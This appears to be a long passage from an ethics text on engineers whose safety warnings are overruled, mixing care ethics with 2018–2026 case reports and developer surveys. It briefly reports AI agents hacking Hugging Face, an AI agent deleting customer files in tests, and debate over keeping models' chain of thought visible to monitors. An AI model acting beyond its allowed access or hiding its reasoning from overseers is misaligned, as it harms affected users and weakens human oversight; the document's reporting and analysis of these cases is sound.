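Attentiveness starts with identifying who depends on the agent. The test report counts deletions in simulated jobs but doesn't identify the people that real deletions would affect. The customer is a business, but the person most exposed to harm might be a patient whose notes were in the deleted folder, or a bookkeeper whom the owner blames for losing the accounts. The company's own support staff will have to take the calls. The engineer could learn a lot about all these people by spending an afternoon going through the customer list with someone from support.

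Responsibility is about who has agreed to look after the customers. The manager has set the release date, but may not have asked anyone to make sure customers have backups, and probably hasn't asked the customers whether they accept the risk. Tronto warned that workers in bureaucracies often "take care of" a problem by passing it on and forgetting about it. An engineer who files the report and considers the matter closed has done this, as has a manager who approves the release and leaves support to deal with the results.

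Competence matters because a warning can't protect anyone if nobody understands it. A busy manager may take an accurate statement such as "The true rate is between 0.15% and 2.2%" to mean "probably under 1%, so fine". At 10,000 runs a week, the observed rate would mean about 75 wrongful deletions. A competent warning would give that figure with the range of 15 to 220, and would name a precaution the manager could approve the same day. Boisjoly's phrase "away from goodness" and Rockwell's ambiguous message about the ice show that capable engineers can fail to warn clearly. The listeners had a duty too, since NASA's managers could have asked Rockwell whether it meant no.

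Responsiveness requires someone to check what happened to the warning. McDonald's warning about the O-rings never reached Aldrich, although NASA's managers had said they would pass it on. In the release case, the manager might promise to warn customers, and the company might email them advice to "review data retention settings before enabling agentic features". The owner of a small shop may not understand what that means. The engineer would find this out only by asking a few customers what they did after reading the email.

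### Caring for people an engineer never meets

Care ethics entered engineering partly through nursing. Kathryn Weaver and Carl Mitcham argued that nurses and engineers need the same moral sensitivity, which includes noticing when something is wrong and imagining yourself in the other person's place. In *How Engineers Can Care from a Distance*, van Grunsven, Marin and colleagues (2023) reply that this comparison is too hasty. They describe a newly qualified nurse, Tina, looking after a pregnant woman who is constantly sick. Tina whispers, watches the patient's face, and waits some minutes until she agrees to take a swallow of water. They contrast this with a description of a day in an engineering firm, which mentions no users, only people sketching, running computer analyses, phoning subcontractors, and celebrating when a product ships. An engineer can't adjust a bridge to the needs of each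 person who will cross it, and the people an engineer sees every day are colleagues and clients.

Van Grunsven and colleagues propose two kinds of care that work at a distance. In one, generalised care, engineers consult a few people as representatives of a larger group. As an example of its absence, they describe designers who built communication devices for non-speaking children without asking any such children which symbols they needed. But a few people may not represent the rest. If one customer in ten has no usable backup, a tester who talks to five customers has a 59% chance of meeting none of them. Talking to 20 would cut that chance to 12%.

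Universalised care responds to the fact that all users depend on technology and are vulnerable when it fails. Engineers provide it mainly through maintenance. For example, keeping a copy of every deleted file for 30 days would protect customers whom nobody at the company has met or thought about. Universalised care seems to require the same things as the old duty to protect the public, but the two may differ in when they end, because maintenance continues for as long as people use the product.

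According to van Grunsven and colleagues, many engineering students see ethics as separate from being good at the job. They base this on their own experience at TU Delft and a discussion with thirteen ethics teachers, which is thin evidence. But a tester who does think this way will consider the job done once the numbers are correct.

Warford (2018), in *Toward a More Caring Code of Engineering Ethics*, wanted the professional codes to counter this attitude. Warford found 40 papers on care in a decade of American engineering education conferences but little mention of it in the codes, and proposed several additions to NSPE's. One applies directly to an overruled engineer, since it would forbid engineers to pass a project on to a colleague or manager "without concern for its outcomes". Another would have engineers communicate with the public in ways that respect people's abilities and concerns,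 and the email about data retention settings would not meet that standard. An ethics board would struggle to decide whether an engineer had felt enough concern, but it could more easily check whether the engineer had asked for the deletion logs after the release. A rule about follow-up would therefore probably work better than one about concern.

In *Ethics of Care for Software Engineering*, Serebrenik and Baltes (2026) apply Noddings's distinction to research in their field. They think researchers care about "industrial impact" in the abstract but rarely care for particular programmers with particular problems, and they suggest this is why research has so little effect on practice. They want every research paper to include the story of a real person who develops software, or who teaches or studies it. Although they write about how researchers treat programmers, rather than how programmers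 treat users, a tester could borrow the idea. A test report might describe one small firm that keeps all its contracts in a single folder and what it would do if the folder vanished. The story should appear next to the failure rate, since a vivid case can make a rare event seem common.

*Ethics by Configuration* (2026), a study of the instruction files that open-source programmers write for their AI coding agents, suggests how easily users are overlooked. It examined which people the ethical rules in these files mention. For accountability, 77% of the files mentioned developers, and for transparency 53% did. Across all the principles, users came up less often than developers, and society and the environment least often. Fairness was the exception, with end users mentioned in 63% of the files, mostly in rules about accessibility and translation. These findings fit van Grunsven and colleagues'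 point about who is close to an engineer during an ordinary day. They don't prove that the programmers care little about users, because a file telling an agent how to work on a project will naturally mention the people working on it.

### After the warning

Other moral theories can also require an engineer to follow up a warning, but care ethicists treat the warning and the follow-up as one act. They consider the care unfinished until someone checks whether the customers are safe. Timing makes a large practical difference. At the upper estimate, 22 customers a week would permanently lose records. If the engineer's follow-up led the company to withdraw the agent after one week instead of four, 66 customers would keep their records at the upper estimate, and four or five would at the lower estimate.

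Colleagues who dissent also need care. Ray (2006), in *Whistleblowing and Organizational Ethics*, writes as a nurse in a psychiatric hospital whose patients came to her about another nurse. She argues that an organisation fails ethically when it doesn't support staff who report breaches of professional standards, and that a better moral community inside it would make external whistleblowing less necessary. The care ethicist Eva Feder Kittay similarly argues that society should pay for someone to look after people who care for others full-time. In the release case, a colleague could offer to check the tester's figures, add a name to the memo, or go along to the meeting with the executive. All of these take much less courage than going to a newspaper. At Thiokol, another engineer's support might have kept Boisjoly and Thompson arguing for longer.

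Such help takes time away from other work. In *Caring or Not Caring for Coworkers*, Antoni, Reinecke and Fotaki (2020) studied two organisations and found that employees continually negotiated how far their responsibility to care extended, sometimes in ways that denied care to coworkers. A team with ten days until a release is likely to define that responsibility narrowly.

Care ethics also changes how the engineer's own needs count morally. An excuse reduces the blame for a wrong act, whereas a moral reason can make the act right. Lepora and Goodin treat fear of dismissal as an excuse in their account of complicity. Consequentialists count a lost salary as a reason, but they give the engineer's sick child the same weight as any other child. Care ethicists think a parent has a special duty to that child. Many of them also include care for oneself. *Feminist Ethics*, a chapter in the textbook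 *Introduction to Ethics*, takes from Gilligan the lesson that being moral need not always mean being selfless.

If the tester supports a disabled parent, or would have to leave the country if fired, they may be right to leave an external disclosure to a colleague who has savings and no dependants, provided that someone makes it if it is needed. This seems fairer than expecting the same sacrifice from everybody who read the report. But customers have sick children too, so even a tester who is caring for one shouldn't write a safety statement that hides the deletions.

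### Colleagues nearby and strangers far away

If duties arise from relationships, an engineer might conclude that colleagues, who could lose their jobs in a scandal, come before customers the engineer knows only as names on a list. Critics have long argued that Noddings's early theory permits this kind of favouritism. The danger is greater in engineering than in nursing, because nurses see their patients.

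Care ethicists have several replies. Noddings came to treat caring about distant people as a motive for justice, which we rely on when we cannot look after them ourselves. Others hold that the most vulnerable people have the strongest claim wherever they live. In the release case, this favours a customer without backups over a colleague who might have a difficult month. Oxley and Wittkower (2011), in *Care and Loyalty in the Workplace*, accept partiality towards colleagues but subordinate it to general moral requirements. On their view, employees should disclose injustices that harm society while still caring for the people close to them. They add that caring for someone can help that person become more caring or help them go on failing. A tester who covers for a manager helps the manager go on failing. Telling the manager in advance about the letter to the executive, and describing the manager's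 reasons fairly in it, would show care for the manager without abandoning the customers. Oxley and Wittkower also acknowledge that loyalty can lead employees to attack and silence whistleblowers.

These replies succeed, but only by adding principles of justice or a general duty to the vulnerable. Edwards (2009) examined three versions of care ethics in nursing and concluded that care ethics is least plausible where it differs most from other approaches, and that its more plausible forms are no better than the principles nurses already used. Edwards is probably right in the case of an engineer deciding whether strangers' safety outweighs colleagues' jobs. Principles settle that question, and care is more useful for deciding how to treat the colleagues.

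### When relationships conflict

Because care ethicists distrust general rules, critics say they give no guidance when two people's needs conflict. Suppose the tester has promised a close friend who works in customer support not to reveal that customers have already complained during a private trial. The complaints would strengthen the warning, but the friend could lose their job for sharing them. Noddings would tell the tester to attend to both the friend and the customers, but the tester is presumably doing that already and still has to decide whether to reveal the complaints.

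Defenders answer that care ethics does contain some principles, such as a duty to care and standards for judging competing needs. Warford adds that the codes face the same difficulty, since two rules can conflict when neither overrides the other. NSPE's rules on notifying authorities and protecting confidential processes are an example. There is also some evidence that people can work through such conflicts by talking. Friedrich and Lüthy observed a cooperative campaign agency whose members disagreed about how to balance autonomy, solidarity and responsibility. They asked about one another's concerns, deliberated together, and responded to what they learned. The tester could do the same by asking whether the friend would agree to share the number of complaints without names, or to let a support manager report them.

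A manager who has already decided has less reason to keep talking than members of a cooperative do. In her answer to the Heinz dilemma, Amy assumed that the druggist would help once he understood, but an overruled engineer has already explained the situation and been refused. It is still worth talking to an executive or a safety board, but the engineer needs some other basis for deciding when to stop talking and act, such as a deadline and a threshold agreed in advance.

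### Who does the caring

Some feminist philosophers worry that care ethics praises the habits of people who have had to serve others. Women do much of society's caring and lose income and influence by doing it, and Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries*, points out that working-class people and people of colour also do a disproportionate share. A company that adopted the language of care could make this worse by expecting a junior tester to phone worried customers, comfort an upset colleague and watch the logs at weekends, while the manager who chose the release date did none of it. People who do ethics work inside companies may already bear similar burdens.

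Tronto's term for the manager's position is "privileged irresponsibility," which lets advantaged people hand the work of care to others and avoid answering for its quality. Her remedy is to treat the division of this work as a matter of politics and power instead of leaving it to whoever feels most concerned. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto disagrees with Noddings's view that caring institutions should resemble good families, arguing that institutions have to make explicit some things that families can leave unstated.

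For the release case, that would mean writing down who reads the deletion logs, how many hours they have for it, and who can withdraw the agent on weekends. Much of the work should fall to the manager, who has the authority to change the outcome. The tester would owe an honest account of the danger and a reasonable effort to learn what happened next. If the manager refuses to assign the rest, the tester can do some of it for a while, but should tell an executive that customers are relying on unpaid work one person does in the evenings.

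## Case reports from AI projects, 2018 to 2026

Everyone in the release case agrees on the test results and on the manager's reason for going ahead, but people in real disputes often disagree about what the warning was and why the employee left. A fact counts as established here if both sides accept it, an official body has found it, or a published document records it. A claim that only one side makes counts as an allegation, however plausible it is.

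### Uber's test cars

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving car division, emailed his superiors that the company's test cars kept having accidents. The email was 890 words long (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*) and, according to Gizmodo, went to Eric Meyhofer, the head of autonomous vehicles, Jon Thomason, the vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. Miller reported damage to a car "nearly every other day in February", which would be about 14 incidents that month. He also thought that some safety drivers, who sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, had not been properly checked or trained. He asked Uber to put a second person back in each car (Leftlane News, 2018, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*).

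Five days later, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests, and its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wrote on Twitter that the company was working with the police to understand what had happened. The public learned of Miller's warning only in December, when the news site The Information published the email after checking it with current and former staff.

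The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in 2019. It found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver was looking at a phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor. It also judged that Uber had removed a safeguard the autumn before the crash by cutting the crew from two people to one. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two employees in each car.

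Miller's remedy was therefore good, and Uber could have adopted it within five days by pairing its existing drivers and running half as many cars. A second person might still not have looked up in time to save Herzberg. The email was also mainly about damaged cars and careless drivers, so before the crash a busy executive could have read it as a complaint about how the division was run rather than as a prediction.

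It is not clear that anyone overruled Miller. The recipients of his email may have rejected his advice, or they may still have been considering it when the car hit Herzberg. The cars kept running either way, so the danger to pedestrians in Tempe was the same. Miller was about to leave for another job, so sending the email carried little risk for him, but he would not be there to follow up on it.

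The email mainly affects how much blame its recipients deserve, because they could no longer plead ignorance of the poor training. Some of them, though, may have had no power to change it. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, faced a criminal penalty. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. As in Nissenbaum's examples of the problem of many hands, she was closest to the failure but had not made the decisions that led to it.

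### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's xAI in 2024 and soon led work on the tools its researchers use to adjust a model's behaviour after its main training. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim says he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. His warnings mainly concerned its chatbot, Grok, and harms ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

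Kim says that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety mechanisms he proposed, although Musk expected the company to test its models properly. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim also alleges in the complaint that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and misrepresented a coding model's metrics to avoid an audit required under European Union rules. He alleges that Ba preferred to release an unsafe model rather than a poorly performing one, and that Musk had to intervene. Kim was due to present his safety findings and recommendations in mid-September 2025, but he says that Ba called him into an office before he could do so and told him they should part ways.

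Much of this has not been established. Grok did post hateful messages in July 2025, calling itself "MechaHitler" in some of them, and xAI apologised, blaming outdated code and manipulation by users. Ba left xAI in February 2026 for the University of Toronto. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented on the suit when newspapers reported it in June 2026.

The apology supports Kim's view that Grok needed better safeguards, but it isn't evidence of why Ba dismissed him. Ba may have dismissed Kim just before a safety presentation to silence him, or he may have already decided to let Kim go for another reason and seen no point in waiting. Ba's messages from that week and Kim's performance reviews would help show which explanation is right, and a court can order xAI to hand them over.

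Kim also had reasons to want attention. He sued a week after the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced him as its president and three days before SpaceX's planned public share sale, when bad publicity could do the company the most damage. This timing is a reason to check his claims, but not to disbelieve them. If the case goes to trial, he will have to repeat them under oath.

If Kim is right about Musk's instructions, Ba was ignoring an order rather than making a decision that was his to make. In the release case, the decision does belong to the manager, so an engineer who appeals to an executive is asking for a different decision. An engineer in Kim's position would be reporting to the person in charge that a subordinate was ignoring an order, which is easier to justify and harder for the supervisor to describe as disloyalty. Musk's alleged intervention over the unsafe model suggests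 that such an appeal can work, although Kim says it did not protect him afterwards.

### The Veterans Affairs fellow

An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had a measurement of what an AI tool did in use, which Kim's public claims lack. He joined the department in October 2020 as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, in a programme that brings technologists into government for a limited term. His task was to shorten veterans' waits for decisions on disability benefits. The department was using the tool to classify claims, and expected it to save three to five days per decision and $1.5 million in labour.

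Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, reports that the fellow tested the tool, found that it made wrong predictions, and told his supervisor in March 2021. He then analysed 716,000 claims and concluded that the tool was delaying them by five days on average, and complicated claims by nine weeks. In April he published a blog post about the problems, with the department's approval.

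The department then repackaged the tool as a new version, with the same classifier, and put it back into use. In May the fellow went to the chief technology officer. By July the department had withdrawn the tool, on the grounds that its model probably did not shorten veterans' waits. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer recommended ending the fellow's contract. The department removed him on 7 July, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

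He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, and the board dismissed the appeal without deciding whether he was right. On 22 September 2026, more than five years after the fellow lost his job, a federal appeals court reversed the dismissal. It held that his allegations of gross mismanagement were detailed enough to give the board jurisdiction, which entitled him to have his case heard. The court did not find that the department had retaliated.

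With a sample of 716,000 claims, chance is an unlikely explanation for his result, but the average could still mislead if the tool handled harder claims than the ones he compared them with. The department withdrew the tool for failing to shorten waits, which does not establish his conclusion that it lengthened them. Still, the department had promised a saving and then accepted that there probably wasn't one, so he was right about the main point. That makes his removal harder to explain. His good rating counts against poor work as the reason, and other possibilities include the limited term of the job, a quarrel over how he had pursued the matter, or retaliation.

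The court's standard would be hard for most AI engineers to meet. The court considered whether using an unmodified tool on live claims again was plausibly a serious error "not debatable among reasonable people". In the release case, reasonable people could debate three deletions in 400 simulated jobs. A concurring opinion warned that the ruling should not discourage the department from experimenting with ways to clear its backlog, but added that the department seemed not to have responded to reasonable attempts to raise concerns. The department could have avoided that criticism and still experimented, for instance by trying the second version on a small share of claims and comparing waiting times before using it on the rest.

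### Balesni, Korbak and Wang at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The company and the researchers agree on part of what happened beforehand but disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

The researchers' warnings were about whether people can see what AI models are doing. Since late 2024 OpenAI has made models that work through a problem by writing out their steps, and staff can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026 researchers were discussing new designs that would reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such a change. According to a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*,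 Balesni sent a link to the proposal to an internal channel of about two dozen people, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and by August he and colleagues had written a similar one. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

That July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Korbak was worried about outside oversight and argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak METR's main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

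On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. To find the source, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

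OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers because they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and denies punishing them for raising concerns. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as alleging a "pattern of misconduct", but OpenAI has not published the details.

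All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says it did not object to the access itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong.

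Korbak used an app OpenAI had not approved, and Wang opened an email meant for someone else. Nobody has publicly shown that any of the three leaked anything, or that OpenAI fired them for their views.

Both explanations could be partly true. A company can discover a real breach and punish it more severely because the employee has been a nuisance. The test is whether OpenAI would have fired someone who sent the same kind of messages but had never criticised its plans. Korbak says that people throughout Silicon Valley treat disappearing messages as good security practice. If other OpenAI staff used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, that would be strong evidence for the researchers' explanation. In April 2024 OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*,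 he described it as a harmless document shared with three outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says he had also warned the board about poor security, so his dismissal is consistent with either explanation and doesn't settle the question.

The disappearing messages did not help the researchers, regardless of what was in them. An engineer who may later have to prove that a conversation was harmless needs a copy of it. Here the usual advice to keep records conflicts with the usual security advice, and an engineer can resolve the conflict by agreeing with the company in advance on a channel whose records both sides can keep.

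In a letter published on 8 October, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside safety groups and warned that the firings had frightened their former colleagues. An OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations in an internal memo. The three had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to shut METR out. OpenAI has since said that it ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The pilot is some evidence against their fear, but it covers only a short period, when many people were watching.

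The claim about frightened colleagues comes from the dismissed researchers, who have an interest in it, but the episode probably did have some such effect. Even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, staff who don't know which message broke which rule can't tell what they may safely say to an auditor. The company may have good reasons to keep the evidence private, such as security or the chance of a lawsuit, but it could still publish the rule. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, and OpenAI could grant that without conceding anything about the dismissals.

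### Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, described METR's report on the Hugging Face hack as a shock. Days later, on 8 September 2026, he resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He wrote on X that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives".

Coxon's complaint was broader than any of the warnings described so far. He argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He also thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, though, as The Next Web points out, he did not call it fake. Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. This is consistent with his complaint, because a company can follow its own safety rules carefully and still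 be doing something too dangerous for anyone to do.

Coxon is not a typical overruled engineer. He has not described a specific test result that a manager rejected. Nobody below the chief executive could have granted what he wanted, so the usual steps of internal dissent would have done little to help him. His statement about Anthropic's conduct makes him more believable, because someone who only wanted to damage a former employer would have left it out.

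The next day Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and can't show how large the danger is. But he broadly shared Coxon's view of the risk and stayed, so they must disagree about something else, such as whether one person can do more good inside the company, or whether helping with such work is wrong regardless of the good it does. Because of Hubinger's reply, Anthropic's leaders also can't later claim that nobody in charge of safety had told them the problem was unsolved.

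### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including some executives, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for an international effort to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Wang signed it and had also coined the term "pacing", according to the letter that she, Balesni and Korbak later sent to OpenAI.

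A joint letter avoids some of the difficulties a lone engineer faces. A manager can dismiss one tester as nervous or resentful, but not 1,100 people at rival companies. The unilateralist's curse is also weaker, since the signers revealed no secrets and the letter would have had little influence if only the most worried person had signed. Because the signers asked for an international effort, a manager can't object that a rival would overtake any company that complied.

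The 1,100 signatures do not show what most staff think, because employees who disagreed with the letter had no reason to respond. Signing a general letter is also much easier than telling one's own manager that a product is unsafe, since signers do not have to stand behind a test result or object to a specific decision that someone could reverse right away.

OpenAI fired Wang about two months after the letter, but more than a thousand other people had also signed it, so her signature alone does little to explain the firing. The letter's influence is also hard to isolate, because Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic endorsed the idea of pacing after Coxon's resignation, when the hack, METR's report and the letter had all been in the news.

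### Six named whistleblowers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders at AI companies find lawyers, has compared six people who spoke publicly about large technology companies. Two of them faced problems much like the one in the release case.

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He reported this inside the company, then to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to the Senate. Microsoft said it had strong internal channels for such reports. It kept the product on the market but later updated some of its safety features. Jones got part of what he wanted, as the release engineer might if the company refused a delay but agreed to keep copies of deleted files.

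Timnit Gebru co-led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. In 2020, executives blocked a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, although her manager had approved it. According to AIWI, Google then pushed her out. Google said that the paper ignored relevant research, and that it accepted Gebru's resignation because it would not meet her conditions for staying. Gebru says she never resigned. Both sides agree that she set conditions and that Google ended her employment at once instead of negotiating a leaving date. Whether this was a resignation or retaliation depends on how one reads her email, but the effect on the team's other researchers was probably much the same.

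The table sets out the six cases.

| Insider and company | Concern | What the insider did or lost | Change that AIWI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Agreements that stopped former staff criticising the company | Refused to sign, putting about $2 million of shares at risk | Public scrutiny of such agreements |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harm from the company's products, which it concealed | Disclosed internal documents and testified | Influence on EU and UK online safety laws |
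| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Sought answers for about a month, then resigned | Google ended the project |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety, after an incident he helped prevent | Faced surveillance and sanctions; won two legal cases and about £10,000 | A recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexualised images | Went to a regulator and the Senate | Updated safety features |
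| Timnit Gebru, Google | Suppressed research on AI risks | Lost her job | A new responsible AI unit |

AIWI finds that in all six cases the insiders tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that the company changed something afterwards. Half of the insiders are known to have had legal support. Three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company concerned. Krupski won in court but remains unemployed. Kokotajlo, who helped to start the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, had put 85% of his family's net worth at risk.

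The insiders all raised their concerns inside the company first, as De George recommends. This counts against the suspicion that whistleblowers go to the press at the first disagreement. But AIWI relied on public sources and the insiders' own accounts and did not contact the companies, and people defending a disclosure have good reason to stress the internal steps they took first.

The finding about change is weaker than it looks, because the six are far from a random sample. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, and people whose disclosures changed nothing are less likely to become well known enough to study. Even in a random sample, six successes out of six would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 54%, by the method used for the release case's test results.

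Some of the changes had also begun before the insider spoke. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government published its draft online safety bill in May 2021. Haugen's disclosures came that autumn, so they could have influenced the final wording of both laws but not the decision to write them. US regulators opened their investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software in August 2021, well before newspapers published Krupski's documents in 2023. About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter protesting against the Chinese search engine that Poulson opposed. Each of these insiders may have made a difference, but other people were also seeking the same changes.

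AIWI's other 16 cases, most of them from 2025 and early 2026, involve people who spoke to journalists anonymously. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its main models from months to days. In another, insiders described a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team had built to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and find out who had seen the information. Such a tool would make it even harder for a tester on a small team to stay anonymous. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 cases and xAI for five. These two companies may behave worse than others, their staff may talk to reporters more readily, or reporters may pay them more attention.

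### The warnings nobody hears about

Most warnings never become public, and the ones that do are unusual. If Uber's executives had put a second person in each car on 14 March 2018 and nobody had died, no newspaper would have printed Miller's email. Kim and the Veterans Affairs fellow are known because they lost their jobs and went to court. A tester whose manager reads the report, agrees and delays the release has no reason to sue or go to the press.

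Mistaken warnings also go unreported, because an engineer who predicted a disaster that never came will seldom want to publicise the prediction, and the employer rarely has a reason to. Some disputes end in settlements that forbid either side to discuss them.

An invented example shows how far this could distort the picture. Suppose that engineers at AI companies give 1,000 safety warnings in a year.

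| What happened | Warnings | Share that become public | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager accepted the warning | 600 | 1 in 300 | 2 |
| The manager rejected it and was right | 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 |
| The manager rejected it and was wrong | 100 | 1 in 5 | 20 |

In this example, managers accepted 60% of the warnings, and three-quarters of those they rejected were false alarms. But a newspaper reader would see 25 cases, in 20 of which a manager had ignored an engineer who was right, and might conclude that managers hardly ever listen and engineers are hardly ever mistaken. Nobody knows the real numbers, and different ones would give different results. An engineer who uses famous cases to estimate how likely they are to be right and how likely a manager is to listen could therefore be badly wrong about both.

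The same bias affects reports of retaliation, since internal arguments often become news because someone was dismissed. These cases can't show what proportion of engineers who object lose their jobs, or whether objecting is riskier at one company than another. Employers are also often slower to give their side publicly, because of pending lawsuits or former employees' privacy, so the available accounts tend to favour the insider.

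Individual cases can still disprove general claims. The Veterans Affairs fellow's case shows that good data, official approval to publish and a satisfactory rating do not guarantee that an employee will keep their job. Hubinger's reply shows that a senior employee can say publicly that the company has no adequate plan and still work there when the news appears. Finding out which case is more typical would require a count of all warnings, including those that worked and those that were wrong. Companies could keep such a count but have little reason to publish it. Outsiders can recover part of it by asking engineers in confidence.

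## Interviews and surveys of AI developers

For several years, researchers have confidentially asked engineers what happens when they worry about a system they are building. Their studies include engineers whose warnings never became news and some whose managers listened. Most are small and rely on volunteers, so they can show how warnings go unaddressed, but they can't establish how often this happens.

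### Knowing the risk without the power to act

Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. According to the university's announcement, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers could readily name problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to because of deadlines, commercial pressure and rewards that favoured speed over rigour. Vlasceanu calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The announcement does not give the number of interviews, so it is unclear how many engineers "many" refers to. The researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings.

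Vlasceanu also describes "compliance theatre", in which an organisation signals concern for ethics but doesn't consistently act on it. This could happen in the release case without anyone lying. The company has a test report, a manager who read it and a stated reason for going ahead, so an auditor who checked only that the documents existed would find nothing wrong.

Hiring may have moved in the same direction. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracks the jobs of people hired to make technology serve human values. Ethics positions, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical compliance jobs came to dominate. Because these are shares, the number of ethics positions fell only if the total number of jobs grew less than about sevenfold. A compliance engineer backed by law might also be harder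 to overrule than an ethicist was.

Some developers say they have more power than Vlasceanu's engineers did. In 2022 researchers asked 40 developers of AI and data systems around the world whether they could pause a project, or pull part of it out of use, while someone investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, 7 said they could not, and the interviewer did not ask the other 3. Sixteen said developers ought to have this authority, but 18 thought it was enough to be able to raise the matter with someone else. Many developers therefore share Boisjoly's view that the decision belongs to managers. Some of the 17 who said they could pause a project may never have tried, and may overestimate how easy it would be.

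### What engineers did after someone refused

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on, what they did, and what made it easier or harder to act. Between May and August 2022, 115 people answered, and 21 of them also gave interviews. The 115 respondents had been writing code for 17 years on average, and 102 of them lived in North America or Europe. Not all of them worked on AI. Their most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

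The outcome depended a good deal on how much of the business a concern called into question. One engineer reported a possible error in a simulation of construction cranes. Several crane accidents were already well known, and the employer investigated thoroughly and traced the error to a data entry mistake. On another job, a client wanted the same engineer to round off the coordinates of houses in software that decided who could buy insurance, which would have wrongly turned some people down. The engineer, who had once lost belongings in a flood, suggested a third answer, "maybe", for houses near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. A developer at a payday lender never raised his concern, because he objected to the business itself and saw no point in asking the founders to close it.

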